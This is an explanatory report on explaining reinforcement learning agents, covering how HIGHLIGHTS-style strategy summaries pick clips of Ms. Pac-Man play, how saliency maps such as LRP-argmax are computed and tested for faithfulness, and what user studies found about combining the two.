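# Combining strategy summaries with saliency maps to explain reinforcement learning agents

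## Reinforcement learning agents and two ways to explain them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent receives a description of its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward over time. The best-known agents play board games and video games, but researchers also develop them for healthcare and transport, where the people affected need some idea of what the agent will do. For example, a driver has to anticipate when a self-driving car will fail and hand back control, and a clinician has to judge whether a recommended treatment fits what the patient wants.

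Explainable reinforcement learning aims to help people understand these agents. It is now a large field: *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. This report concerns two of its techniques. A strategy summary is a short video of moments chosen to show how an agent behaves overall. A saliency map is a coloured overlay on an image that marks which parts mattered for one decision. It is natural to try combining them by overlaying saliency maps on the summary video.

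The direct evidence on whether combining the two methods helps comes mainly from one experiment, reported in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021). It used agents that play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. People who watched clips chosen for their importance were better at judging the agents than people who watched random clips. Adding saliency maps to the clips had small and mixed effects, none of them statistically significant.

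### The game

Ms. Pac-Man moves through a maze, eats what lies in the corridors and tries to avoid the roaming ghosts. Almost everything in the maze is worth points.

| Object | Points | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pill | 10 | None |
| Power pill | 50 | Turns the ghosts blue for a short time, so that Ms. Pac-Man can eat them |
| Blue ghosts, eaten one after another | 200, 400, 800, 1,600 | Sends the ghost back to its starting area |
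| Cherry | 100 | None; cherries appear at random intervals and wander through the maze |

A power pill is worth as many points as five ordinary pills, and a player who then catches four blue ghosts earns another 3,000 points. Ms. Pac-Man loses a life if she touches a ghost that is not blue, but the score does not go down.

Huber and colleagues picked this game because it depends less on quick reactions than some other Atari games and allows different strategies. It also needs no special knowledge, so they could explain the rules to ordinary participants in a few minutes.

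### State, action, reward, policy and Q-value

Suppose Ms. Pac-Man stands at a junction with a ghost approaching from the right. The corridor to the left is empty except for a power pill at the far end, five moves away. The path upwards has a row of six ordinary pills, but a player who takes it will run into a second ghost at the end.

The state is this whole situation, as the agent receives it. The actions are the moves available to the agent. The reward is the number that follows each move, here the points just scored. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its action in every state, including states in which nobody has watched it play.

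Going up gives the larger immediate reward, 10 points compared with none for going left. But the better choice also depends on later rewards, which the Q-value includes. The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Later rewards usually count for a little less, because they are multiplied by a discount factor for every move of delay. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and Ms. Pac-Man, having gone left, eats the power pill on the fifth move and a blue ghost on the tenth. Ignoring everything after that, the Q-value of going left is 50 × 0.99⁴ + 200 × 0.99⁹, or about 231. The six pills upwards add up to about 59 after discounting. An agent with accurate Q-values therefore goes left down the empty corridor.

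The agent has to learn these values, and the standard method, Q-learning, does it by correcting one guess with the next. Saulières gives the rule as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where s is the state, a the action, r the reward received, s′ the state that follows, γ the discount factor and α a learning rate that sets the size of the correction. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Say the current guess for going left is 100. The agent goes left, receives nothing, and arrives in a state whose best action has an estimated value of 200. The rule compares 100 with 0 + 0.99 × 200 = 198 and, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises the guess to 109.8. So the value of the power pill seeps backwards along the corridor, one move at a time, until the empty junction at its entrance carries a high value too.

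### From pixels to nine numbers

A table of Q-values would work for a tiny maze, but a video game has far too many states. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that computes the values from the picture. An Atari frame measures 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours. The program that Huber and colleagues used turns each frame grey and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels. It then stacks the last four frames, because a single frame does not show which way a ghost is moving. The resulting block of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers is the state.

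The block passes through three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to detect local patterns, and then through two fully connected layers, which combine what the filters found. The network outputs nine numbers, one Q-value for each meaningful position of the Atari joystick: do nothing, up, down, left, right and the four diagonals. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced this design and describes its main advantage as having one output per action, so that a single pass through the network yields all the values. The agent takes the action with the highest value and repeats it for four frames before choosing again. Several of the nine actions can have the same effect. In many corridors, for example, "left" and "up-left" move Ms. Pac-Man the same way.

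No part of this chain has an entry for "ghost" or "power pill". The network receives greyscale images, so the blue of an edible ghost, the most important signal in the game for a human player, appears only as a difference in brightness.

Deep Q-networks score below the average human player on this game. The later paper *Agent57* (Badia, Piot et al., 2020) presented the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the usual test set. This stronger agent's Q-values are no easier to interpret, though. Agent57 trains a family of 32 policies, and its Q-values combine the expected game score with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The experiment on combined explanations used the older, weaker kind of agent, so its results may not carry over to newer ones.

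### Why the agent is hard to understand

The nine Q-values behind each decision are hard to interpret because each one compresses everything the agent expects to happen later into a single number. A value of 231 for "left" could stand for a power pill and one ghost, or for a long safe stretch of ordinary pills. Rewards may also arrive long after the decisions that earned them. Skiing, which Badia and colleagues describe, is the extreme case among the Atari games. The player gets a five-second penalty for each missed gate, but the reward comes only at the end of the run, so the score doesn't reflect a mistake when it happens.

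The number of states is another difficulty. A person can watch an agent for an hour without seeing what it does in some rare and dangerous position, and with 28,224 inputs nobody can check every possible state.

The third difficulty is that the agent has no written goal. Some older planning systems, such as those in the belief-desire-intention tradition, store their goals explicitly, so a person can read them. Huber and colleagues point out that a policy trained by reinforcement learning does not. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the ordinary game score contains no penalty for being caught by a ghost, so an agent trained on it learns to avoid ghosts only because being caught stops it from collecting points. Someone who knew the reward function would still have to watch the agent to find out how well it had learned to avoid them.

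Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour is also hard for people, even with explanations. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) reports a survey in which users had to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. With the best explanation method, they reached 53.0% accuracy. The survey itself may be partly responsible for the low accuracy, since several participants found the task or the explanations confusing and there were no attention checks after the opening questions.

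### Global and local explanations

Researchers commonly sort explanations by how much of the agent's behavior they cover. A global explanation describes the whole policy across many situations, while a local explanation accounts for one action in one state. The field has not settled on a single classification, and Saulières prefers to ask what a method explains (the policy, a sequence of moves or a single action) and how. Work on combined explanations uses the global/local split.

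The most common way to explain a whole policy, with 88 works in Saulières's count, is to write it in a readable form such as a decision tree, a set of rules or a short program. That suits agents whose inputs already have names, like speed or distance, but not agents that work from raw pixels, because a rule about the brightness of the pixel in row 41 would mean nothing to a reader. Some researchers get round this by first extracting objects from the image. A strategy summary avoids the problem by showing clips of the agent playing, which people already know how to watch. The usual rule for picking the clips looks for states in which the choice of action makes a large difference to the Q-values.

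A saliency map is a local explanation. For one state, it scores each region of the input by how much that region contributed to the network's output, and displays the scores as a heat map over the frame. Both techniques are post-hoc, meaning they are applied after training and don't change the agent.

A strategy summary might include the clip in which Ms. Pac-Man turns left at the junction, runs down the empty corridor, eats the power pill and catches the ghost. Viewers learn what the agent does there, and after four more clips they have a fair idea of its style. But the clip doesn't show why the agent turned left. It may have been going for the pill at the end of the corridor, or avoiding the ghost on the right, in which case it would have turned left even without the pill. It might also have a fixed habit of turning left at that junction. These explanations predict different behaviour elsewhere,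 and viewers can't tell from the video alone which is right.

A saliency map of the same moment gives evidence on that question. If the map highlights the approaching ghost and leaves the far end of the corridor dark, the explanation based on the pill becomes less plausible. The map covers only that one state, so it does not show whether the agent chases ghosts once they turn blue or ever goes after cherries.

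Huber and colleagues argue for combining the two techniques because each supplies what the other leaves out. They also draw on a study of image classification in which Alqaraawi and colleagues tested saliency maps with users and concluded that explanations of single instances were not enough without some global information. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) later kept the global strategy summaries but replaced the local saliency maps with reward decomposition.

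I find the argument persuasive, but it is limited to what information is on the screen. Only a test with people can settle whether a viewer can take in a moving game and a moving heat map at the same time and draw the right conclusion from the two together.

A more practical reason to consider the two together is that a saliency map always belongs to a particular state, so anyone who shows saliency maps of an agent has to choose which states to show. That choice is already a kind of global explanation, though perhaps a careless one. Huber and colleagues therefore did not include a group that saw saliency maps alone, since no such condition is possible. In earlier studies of local explanations, researchers also chose the states, sometimes by hand, but did not treat that choice as part of what they were testing.

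## How a strategy summary picks the moments to show

The designer of a strategy summary sets the number and length of its clips, and an algorithm selects the clips from recordings of the agent's play. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) defines this task as choosing k sequences of l consecutive states, together with the actions the agent took in them. It uses sequences because a single frame shows too little; a picture of Ms. Pac-Man beside a ghost, for example, doesn't show whether she got away.

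The HIGHLIGHTS paper compares a strategy summary to the highlight reels that sports scouts prepare, except that a summary should also include the agent's failures. Its algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, fills the summary with the states in which the choice of action matters most.

### Scoring a state

Amir and Amir call the score a state's importance:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

This is the gap between the best available action and the worst, as the agent estimates them.

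Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the importance score with Pac-Man positions. In a corridor with walls above and below and little nearby, left and right lead to about the same future reward, so importance is low. With a blue ghost just to the right, importance is high because any other move misses the ghost. It is also high with a dangerous ghost just to the left, because moving left costs a life. The score doesn't distinguish opportunities from dangers, so the clips show both.

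The formula comes from research on agents that teach other agents. Clouse introduced it as a rough gauge of a learner's confidence. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) used it to decide when a teaching agent with a limited number of hints should give one. If every action in a state has the same Q-value, it doesn't matter which one the student takes, so a hint there is wasted. In a typical game of Pac-Man, the formula's value peaked periodically. Amir and Amir used the formula to choose which moments to show a human viewer, whose patience is limited.

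### Filling the five places

HIGHLIGHTS works while the agent plays. With the settings of the 2018 experiments, it does the following.

1. The agent plays 50 games. At each step the program adds the new state and action to a running list of the last 40 and drops the oldest.
2. The program computes the importance of the new state.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the state gets a place. If the summary is full, the state gets a place only when its importance exceeds the lowest in the summary, and the clip with that lowest score drops out.
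4. Ten steps later, the program saves the running list as the clip for that state. The clip therefore holds 29 states before the important one, the important one itself and 10 after it.
5. For 50 steps after a state has got a place, no other state can enter. This keeps the clips from overlapping.

The program stores the clips in a priority queue, a list that gives quick access to its lowest-scoring entry, so it never needs to keep the full recordings. As a result, step 5 is somewhat crude. If a mildly important state enters the queue and a far more important one follows 30 steps later, the program skips the later one. This probably matters little over 50 games, since similar moments recur.

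Repetition is a worse problem. Suppose the five clips score 310, 280, 260, 190 and 150. The top three all show Ms. Pac-Man about to catch a blue ghost, and the last shows her escaping from a dead end. If a new state scores 200 and also shows her about to catch a blue ghost, HIGHLIGHTS replaces the escape with it, so four of the five clips show the same kind of moment.

Amir and Amir wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, to prevent this by changing the comparison in step 3. It finds the state in the summary most similar to the new one and compares the new score with that state's score alone. Here the most similar state is one of the three catches. The new state's score of 200 is lower than all three of their scores, so the program rejects it and the escape stays in the summary. The method needs a measure of distance between states. For states that are lists of features, Amir and Amir suggest Euclidean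 distance.

### From four moves to nine joystick positions

The 2018 agents had at most four moves in any state and computed their Q-values from seven hand-built features. Huber and colleagues wanted summaries of deep Q-networks with nine joystick positions, and there the gap between best and worst worked poorly. Their explanation is that an agent may settle on "left" and hardly ever try the often equivalent "up-left". Training then gives the network little information about the neglected action, and its Q-value can be arbitrarily low. When they counted how often their three agents chose each action, two showed a clear bias against some of them. They therefore replaced the lowest value with the second-highest:

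I(s) = max Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a).

Amir and Amir had already warned that their measure might not make sense in games with many actions, because an agent never considers the worst action.

An example with invented numbers shows an advantage and a possible drawback of the change. In one state, Ms. Pac-Man is in a horizontal corridor with a ghost about to reach her from the right. Three joystick positions take her left to safety, and she loses a life with any of the other six. In the second state, she is in a quiet corridor where every move is about equally good, but the agent has rarely tried "down-right" and greatly underestimates its value.

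| Joystick position | Ghost on the right | Quiet corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 231 | 304 |
| Up-left | 229 | 303 |
| Down-left | 224 | 303 |
| Do nothing | 45 | 302 |
| Up | 44 | 302 |
| Down | 41 | 301 |
| Right | 40 | 301 |
| Up-right | 38 | 300 |
| Down-right | 12 | 20 |
| **Highest minus lowest** | 219 | 284 |
| **Highest minus second-highest** | 2 | 1 |

Highest-minus-lowest ranks the quiet corridor above the state with the ghost because of one bad estimate. Huber and colleagues wanted to avoid this error, and their formula does, giving the corridor a score of 1. But it gives the state with the ghost only 2, although two thirds of the joystick positions there are fatal. The score is low because "left" and "up-left" are the same move and have nearly the same value. An agent with perfect Q-values would value them equally, and the score would be zero. The formula can therefore miss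 a decisive moment when the agent has two ways of making the right move, and this risk grows as the agent's estimates improve. This is an inference from the formula, not a finding of Huber and colleagues.

It is unclear how often this happened with their agents. An agent that neglects "up-left" may undervalue it, which widens the gap again, and two of the three agents did neglect some actions. The clips also helped viewers in the 2021 study. An easy fix would be to treat positions that produce the same move as one action. The state with the ghost would then score 231 − 45 = 186 and the quiet corridor 304 − 302 = 2.

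Researchers have not settled on one formula. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) developed a similar method in parallel. It subtracts the mean Q-value from the highest, so a state counts as critical when acting at random would be much worse than acting well. With the numbers above, this gives 131 for the ghost and 33 for the quiet corridor, which correctly ranks the ghost higher. *I Don't Think So* (2021), a study of how to compare two agents, adopted highest-minus-second-highest for its baseline. The later experiment with reward bars used the same formula for Ms. Pac-Man but kept highest-minus-lowest for a driving game with five actions. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which tests written summaries against video ones, describes HIGHLIGHTS with the original formula.

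Some papers question whether a large gap marks an important state. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the highest-minus-lowest gap to a miniature Pac-Man and found that, when the task was to eat, the important states had Pac-Man right beside the food. The gap is large there because he can either eat the food or walk away from it, but nobody needs guidance at that point. *Know your Trajectory* (Clifford F, Jay and colleagues, 2025) argues that a state with a large gap is less critical if several actions are about equally good. It multiplies the gap by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, then ranks runs of a simulated moon lander by their average score. The top five runs by the plain gap all lasted until the 1,000-step limit, with an average reward of 117. The top five by the new score averaged 319 steps and a reward of 207.

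That result is less relevant here than it may seem. Clifford F and colleagues were looking for the best runs in a mixture of good and bad ones, but a summary of a poor agent should show it playing poorly.

### Choosing from a recording

Huber and colleagues also recorded 10,000 steps of each agent and chose the clips afterwards, instead of during play. A deep network takes longer to make each decision than the 2018 agents did, and computing saliency maps adds more time. Choosing clips afterwards also makes the selection easier to reproduce. The original game always starts the same way, so they made the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start.

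The program sorts the recorded states by importance and works down the list. It skips any state too similar to one already in the summary, which also includes the states surrounding each chosen one. It measures similarity by Euclidean distance over all 28,224 brightness values. To set the threshold, Huber and colleagues drew 1,000 random states from the recording, computed the distance between every pair and took the 3rd percentile. Two states count as too similar if they are closer than 97% of random pairs. They chose 3% by looking at samples until they saw no obvious duplicates.

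They describe this as equivalent to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, but the rule is slightly different. In the 2018 version, a new state always competes with its nearest match, however little the two have in common, whereas the later version has a cut-off. Pixel distance is also a crude measure of whether two moments are alike. The same narrow escape in opposite corners of the maze gives two very different pictures, while a dangerous ghost and an edible one in the same spot differ only in the brightness of a few pixels. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping states by the activity in the last hidden layer of the agent's network, then showing the most critical state from each group.

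The finished summaries again had five clips, each showing a chosen state, the 10 states before it and the 10 after it. At four frames per state and 30 frames per second, a clip lasts just under three seconds.

### Random clips as the comparison

To test whether careful selection helps, researchers need randomly selected clips for comparison. Huber and colleagues drew five states at random from the same recording and cut a clip of the same length around each. They call the result a likelihood-based summary. Every recorded state has an equal chance of being drawn, so the situations the agent meets most often are the most likely to appear. A random draw can be unusually good or bad, so they made ten versions and assigned them to viewers at random.

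A random summary is a fair baseline. It gives roughly the impression someone would get from watching the agent at random moments, and it represents ordinary play better than HIGHLIGHTS does. Amir and Amir used the same kind of baseline in 2018, along with a second that showed the first five clips of the agent's play.

The test used three Ms. Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and had average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants saw summaries of two agents side by side, without the score, and chose the agent they would want to play for them. Each correct choice earned 10 cents. In the first experiment, 40 people made nine choices each, comparing every pair of agents using HIGHLIGHTS summaries, random clips and opening clips. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with opening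 clips. The opening clips misled people who compared the weakest agent with the strongest, perhaps because the strongest took more risks early on.

The advantage over random clips in that experiment was significant for only one pair, the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training. In the second experiment, with 48 new participants, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for all three pairs. The odds of choosing correctly were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The two versions differed significantly only on the hardest pair, the agents with 200 and 400 games. Participants who chose correctly there often mentioned that the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary showed the weaker agent being caught by a ghost.

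People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS made no difference to confidence on the pair where it improved accuracy. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary think they have seen enough because they do not know what it left out.

Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit with simulated cars. Sixty people learned about two driving agents from either ten critical states each, ten random states each or a minute of continuous driving, then said when they would take the wheel. Only the people who had seen critical states chose to take over significantly more often from the worse agent.

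### The agent's own estimates decide

All of these formulas use the agent's own Q-values to score how important a state is. If an agent has never learned that ghosts are dangerous, its Q-values next to a ghost may be nearly equal, so the state gets a low score and the summary leaves out the moments that would reveal the flaw. Participants clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the baselines only for the strongest agent, and Amir and Amir offer one possible explanation, that the weaker agents' Q-values were too inaccurate to pick good moments. They suggest combining the importance scores of several agents so that the summary doesn't depend on one agent's errors.

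A summary also doesn't show how often the agent does something. Five clips from 50 games can show an agent luring ghosts towards a power pill, but not whether it did so in every game or only once. Amir and Amir think a summary should tell viewers how likely each situation is, because their participants sometimes justified a choice by citing a single event.

In principle, viewers could learn from what a summary omits. If a summary of a self-driving car's most important moments never includes a red light, a careful passenger might conclude that the car doesn't understand red lights. Huang and colleagues tested this idea in the game Pong, using hand-made sets of critical states, each with at most one flaw. Participants who saw the agent make the wrong move in a critical state trusted it much less than participants who saw a flawless set. When a critical state was missing, trust did not fall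 significantly, and participants were only slightly more inclined to take control. Pong is a simple game, and these participants already knew which moments mattered. A gap in five short clips is probably harder to notice in a game like Ms. Pac-Man, which has many more kinds of danger.

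## How a saliency map is made and laid over the game

Nobody can tell from a network's weights alone which parts of a frame in a summary clip its Q-values depended on, so researchers work it out indirectly. They can change part of the picture and measure how far the output moves, or trace the calculation backwards and assign each part of the picture a share of the output. The maps in the Ms. Pac-Man study were made the second way, but the first is easier to follow, and its weaknesses help explain those of the second.

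### Blurring the picture patch by patch

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made their maps by smudging one small region of the screen at a time and running the network again. If the output changes a lot, the region mattered. They define the smudged frame as

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M,

where I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of the whole frame and (i, j) is the pixel at the centre of the smudge. M is a mask, a grid of numbers that are close to 1 at (i, j) and fade towards 0 further away, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Near the centre the result is almost entirely the blurred copy, and some way off it is the original frame.

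Earlier methods covered the region with a grey square. Greydanus and colleagues blurred it instead, because a square adds new edges and a new colour that may affect the network's output, while a blur mostly removes information. In Pong, for example, blurring turns the ball into a smear, so the network gets less precise information about its position. They also rejected the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, because changing the image along the gradient tends to produce pictures that the game would never show.

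The score of the region around (i, j) at time t is

S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π(I₁, …, Iₜ) − π(I₁, …, I′ₜ)‖².

I₁ to Iₜ are the frames the agent has seen so far, and I′ₜ is the latest frame with the smudge at (i, j). The function π gives the agent's score for each action, before the agent converts the scores into probabilities. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of scores. The ½ is a convention and does not affect which regions stand out. The formula includes the whole sequence of frames because these agents had a memory. For a deep Q-network, the action scores are the nine Q-values.

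Greydanus and colleagues did this at every fifth pixel, across and down. Their frames were 80 by 80 pixels, so one map took 16 × 16 = 256 smudges, each requiring an extra run of the network. They then stretched the grid of scores to the size of the screen and added it to one of the three colour channels. Their agents also separately estimated how good the current situation was, and the researchers made a second map for that estimate in the same way.

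The maps were useful for finding faults in agents. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to track Ms. Pac-Man's position by the corridors she had already emptied, and they paid no attention to the ghosts. Greydanus and colleagues suspected this was because the game has no penalty for being caught.

### Removing one object at a time

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) scores whole objects. The program finds each ghost, pill or cherry by sliding a small template image across the screen, paints the object over with the background colour and runs the network again. The object's score is w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a), where a is the action the agent chose, s is the original state and sₒ is the same state without the object. The difference is not squared, so the score can be positive or negative. If going left is worth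 231 with a power pill in view and 180 without it, the pill scores +51. If removing a ghost raises the value from 231 to 260, the ghost scores −29. The drawback is that somebody has to supply a template for every kind of object.

### Which action the score is about

Both scores can mark a feature as important even when it does not explain the agent's move. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, show this with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but taking it off the board changes the value of every move White could make, so the methods of Greydanus and Iyer both mark it as important.

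Puri and colleagues score a region by changing it and combining two quantities. They convert the Q-values into shares that add up to one. The first quantity, Δp, is how much the chosen action's share falls after the change. The second is K = 1/(1 + D), where D measures how much the change alters the other actions' shares relative to one another. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either is low.

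In an invented example, an agent with three actions goes left, towards a blue ghost that it can eat. Hiding the ghost lowers the value of going left but doesn't change the values of the other two actions. Hiding the points display at the edge of the screen lowers all three values equally, perhaps because a high total usually means the agent is doing well.

| What is hidden | Q left | Q right | Q up | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues | Puri and colleagues |
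|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 1 | 1 | | | |
| Blue ghost | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Points display | 2 | −1 | −1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Removing the points display doesn't change how strongly the agent prefers left. The squared change still ranks the display above the ghost, and the signed change ranks them equally. Only the third method assigns the display zero saliency.

The first two scores aren't wrong, because the display did affect the agent's estimate of how good its position was, and someone might want to know that. But a viewer who sees a bright patch on a video of Ms. Pac-Man turning left will probably take it as a reason for the turn.

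### Passing the score backwards

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 for image classifiers. It starts from one output of the network, here the Q-value of the chosen action, and distributes that value backwards, layer by layer, until every input pixel has a share, called its relevance. LRP does not require altering the input image.

Huber and colleagues write the two conditions that any version must meet as

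Rⱼ = Σₖ Rⱼ←ₖ and Σⱼ Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ.

Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k, and Rⱼ←ₖ is the part of it that k passes back to neuron j in the previous layer. The first condition requires a neuron's relevance to equal the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds. The second requires each neuron to pass back exactly as much as it received. The total relevance is therefore the same in every layer. If going left has a Q-value of 231, the relevance of the 28,224 inputs adds up to 231.

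The conditions do not specify how a neuron divides its relevance, and the choice greatly affects the saliency map. Suppose a neuron has relevance 10 and receives input from four neurons, A to D. Each contributes its activation multiplied by the weight of its connection. Three contributions are positive and one is negative.

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 6 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 8 |
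| Relevance, shared in proportion to all contributions | 7.5 | 3.75 | 1.25 | −2.5 | 10 |
| Relevance under the z⁺ rule | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Relevance under the argmax rule | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The z⁺ rule sets negative contributions to zero and shares the relevance in proportion to the positive ones. Here the positive contributions add up to 10, the same as the relevance being shared, so A, B and C get relevance equal to their contributions of 6, 3 and 1. With a relevance of 20, they would get 12, 6 and 2. The argmax rule gives all the relevance to the largest contributor.

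Huber and colleagues combined both rules in a method they call LRP-argmax. Working backwards from the Q-value, they applied the z⁺ rule through the two fully connected layers to the last convolutional layer. They then used the argmax rule down to the first convolutional layer, keeping only the strongest path at each step. From there to the pixels, they returned to the z⁺ rule, because using argmax there as well highlighted only a few scattered pixels. They could instead have coloured the whole area that each remaining neuron responds to, but that would have lost the differences inside the area.

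The z⁺ rule alone produced a map that was too crowded. On a Ms. Pac-Man screen, it highlighted nearly every object, while LRP-argmax highlighted mainly the area around Ms. Pac-Man. Huber gives two more reasons for using a sparser map. A review of how people explain things to each other found that they prefer a few selected causes to a complete list, and viewers of a video have no time to weigh positive evidence against negative.

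If the two largest contributions were 6 and 5.9, the argmax rule would still give the second nothing, so the map would hide how close they were. Huber and colleagues accept that the crowded map, made without this rule, might be more useful to someone trying to improve the agent.

LRP is also fast, since it needs only one backward pass through the network. The blur method can be slower. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022), a single map took about 22 seconds with the smallest possible smudges, although larger smudges cut this time drastically.

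### Scrambling the network to test the map

A saliency map can look sensible but have little to do with the agent. A method that mostly picks out edges and bright objects would mark ghosts and pills in any Ms. Pac-Man frame, whatever the network had learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check for this problem. The tester replaces the weights of the network's last layer with random numbers and makes the map again, then randomizes the layer before it too, and continues back to the first layer. If the map stays the same after a layer is randomized, it doesn't depend on what the agent learned in that layer.

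Huber and colleagues ran this check on LRP-argmax with 1,000 Ms. Pac-Man states. They compared the maps from before and after randomizing the weights by pixel ranking, image structure and edge directions. They also compared each new map with an inverted copy of the original and kept the higher similarity, in case randomizing had only flipped the map's sign. Structural similarity remained fairly high throughout, which they attributed to the large areas of zeros that all the sparse maps share. Apart from that, the maps changed as more layers were randomized, so they depend on the learned weights. Randomizing the fully connected layers, however, made little difference.

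A saliency map that barely depends on the network's fully connected layers is seriously limited, because it will look much the same for "left" as for "right". The convolutional layers do the same computation whichever action one wants to explain, and the fully connected layers then turn the detected features into nine different Q-values.

If the map highlights the approaching ghost at the junction described earlier, that is decent evidence that the ghost affected the network's output. It is much weaker evidence about how the ghost affected the choice, such as whether the agent turned left to escape, because the map for walking straight into the ghost might well highlight the ghost too.

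Huber and colleagues point out that methods that separate the actions tend to have other problems, such as producing noisy maps or leaving some layers out of the analysis.

### How faithful the maps are

Passing the sanity check shows only that a map depends on the network. A map is faithful if its brightest pixels are the ones that mattered most to the network. Huber, Limmer and André tested the faithfulness of five methods that work by altering the picture. They used deep Q-networks trained on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with 1,000 states from each game.

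The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues did badly on the sanity check because its maps hardly changed when the output layer was randomized. Replacing the blur with black circles did not help, but scoring only the change in the chosen action, instead of the squared change over all actions, made the maps depend far more on the weights. The weakness was therefore in the scoring formula, as Puri and colleagues had argued, and not in the blur.

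The main test of a saliency map first replaces the whole input with black or random noise. It then restores 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, starting with those the map ranks highest, and runs the agent after each step. If the map is faithful, the agent's output should rise early, so the test scores the map by the area under the output curve.

Huber, Limmer and André measured two outputs. One was the Q-value of the chosen action, which largely reflects how good the situation is. The other was the action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of all nine actions. The advantage better reflects why the agent preferred that action, and Huang and colleagues used the same subtraction to find critical states.

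No method did well on everything, even after a search over 4,918 combinations of settings. With black as the starting picture, covering patches in black gave very good results for the Q-value, and the method of Puri and colleagues was best for the advantage. Both did very poorly when the starting picture was noise. Switching them to grey patches and blur improved their results on noise but lowered their results on black to about the level of random maps. In the original comparison, random maps beat all five methods at explaining the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders when the test used noise.

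The result depends heavily on what counts as removing information, which the researcher has to decide beforehand. Black is a reasonable choice for Ms. Pac-Man, where a black patch more or less deletes the object under it. Huber, Limmer and André advise researchers to settle first on the question they want answered, rather than adjust the settings until the maps look right. A map tuned this way may convince people without matching the agent's reasoning.

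Here too, most of the methods frequently highlighted the score on the Ms. Pac-Man screen, but none of the inspected maps from the method of Puri and colleagues did. The score is a good indicator of how the game is going, but a player does not need it to choose the next move.

The benchmark did not include LRP-argmax, so the maps that people saw in the 2021 study have no score from it. Those maps probably explain the value of the situation better than the choice of move, because LRP distributes the whole Q-value and LRP-argmax depends very little on the layers that separate the actions. This is a guess based on how the method works, and the uncovering test could check it.

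Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to get round the problem that there is no correct map to compare with and that different methods can disagree. They also cite a finding by Atrey and colleagues that researchers had tested only 7% of the claims they based on such maps. They use LRP to compute the relevance of each pixel, add up the relevance of all the pixels that belong to an object, average over 50 inputs, and compare agents or stages of training on the same inputs. Because the inputs are the same, a rise in the relevance of the ghosts during training must come from a change in the weights. They then repeat the main results with gradient and perturbation methods and check them against the agent's behaviour. This is far more trustworthy than looking at one heat map, but it produces statistics for researchers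 rather than something a viewer can watch.

A more radical way to check saliency maps is to use a system whose workings are fully known. Greydanus and colleagues had done a small version of this by adding "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded an expert's next move. Agents trained with the hints came to rely on them, and the maps highlighted them. That is a fairly easy test, because the cue was added on purpose and sat apart from the rest of the game. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari console in software so that gradient-based explanation methods can run on it. Their versions match the reference emulator pixel for pixel on all 64 games they support. Researchers can therefore check an explanation of, say, how the joystick moves a figure against the actual mechanism. So far Maier and colleagues have shown only that this is feasible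 and have not ranked any methods. The reasons for a trained agent's actions also remain as hidden as before, so a method could do well on the console and still fail on the agent.

### Laying the map over the video

Huber and colleagues had to overlay their heat maps on moving clips, which is harder than displaying one on a still picture. Most of the work went into preventing flicker.

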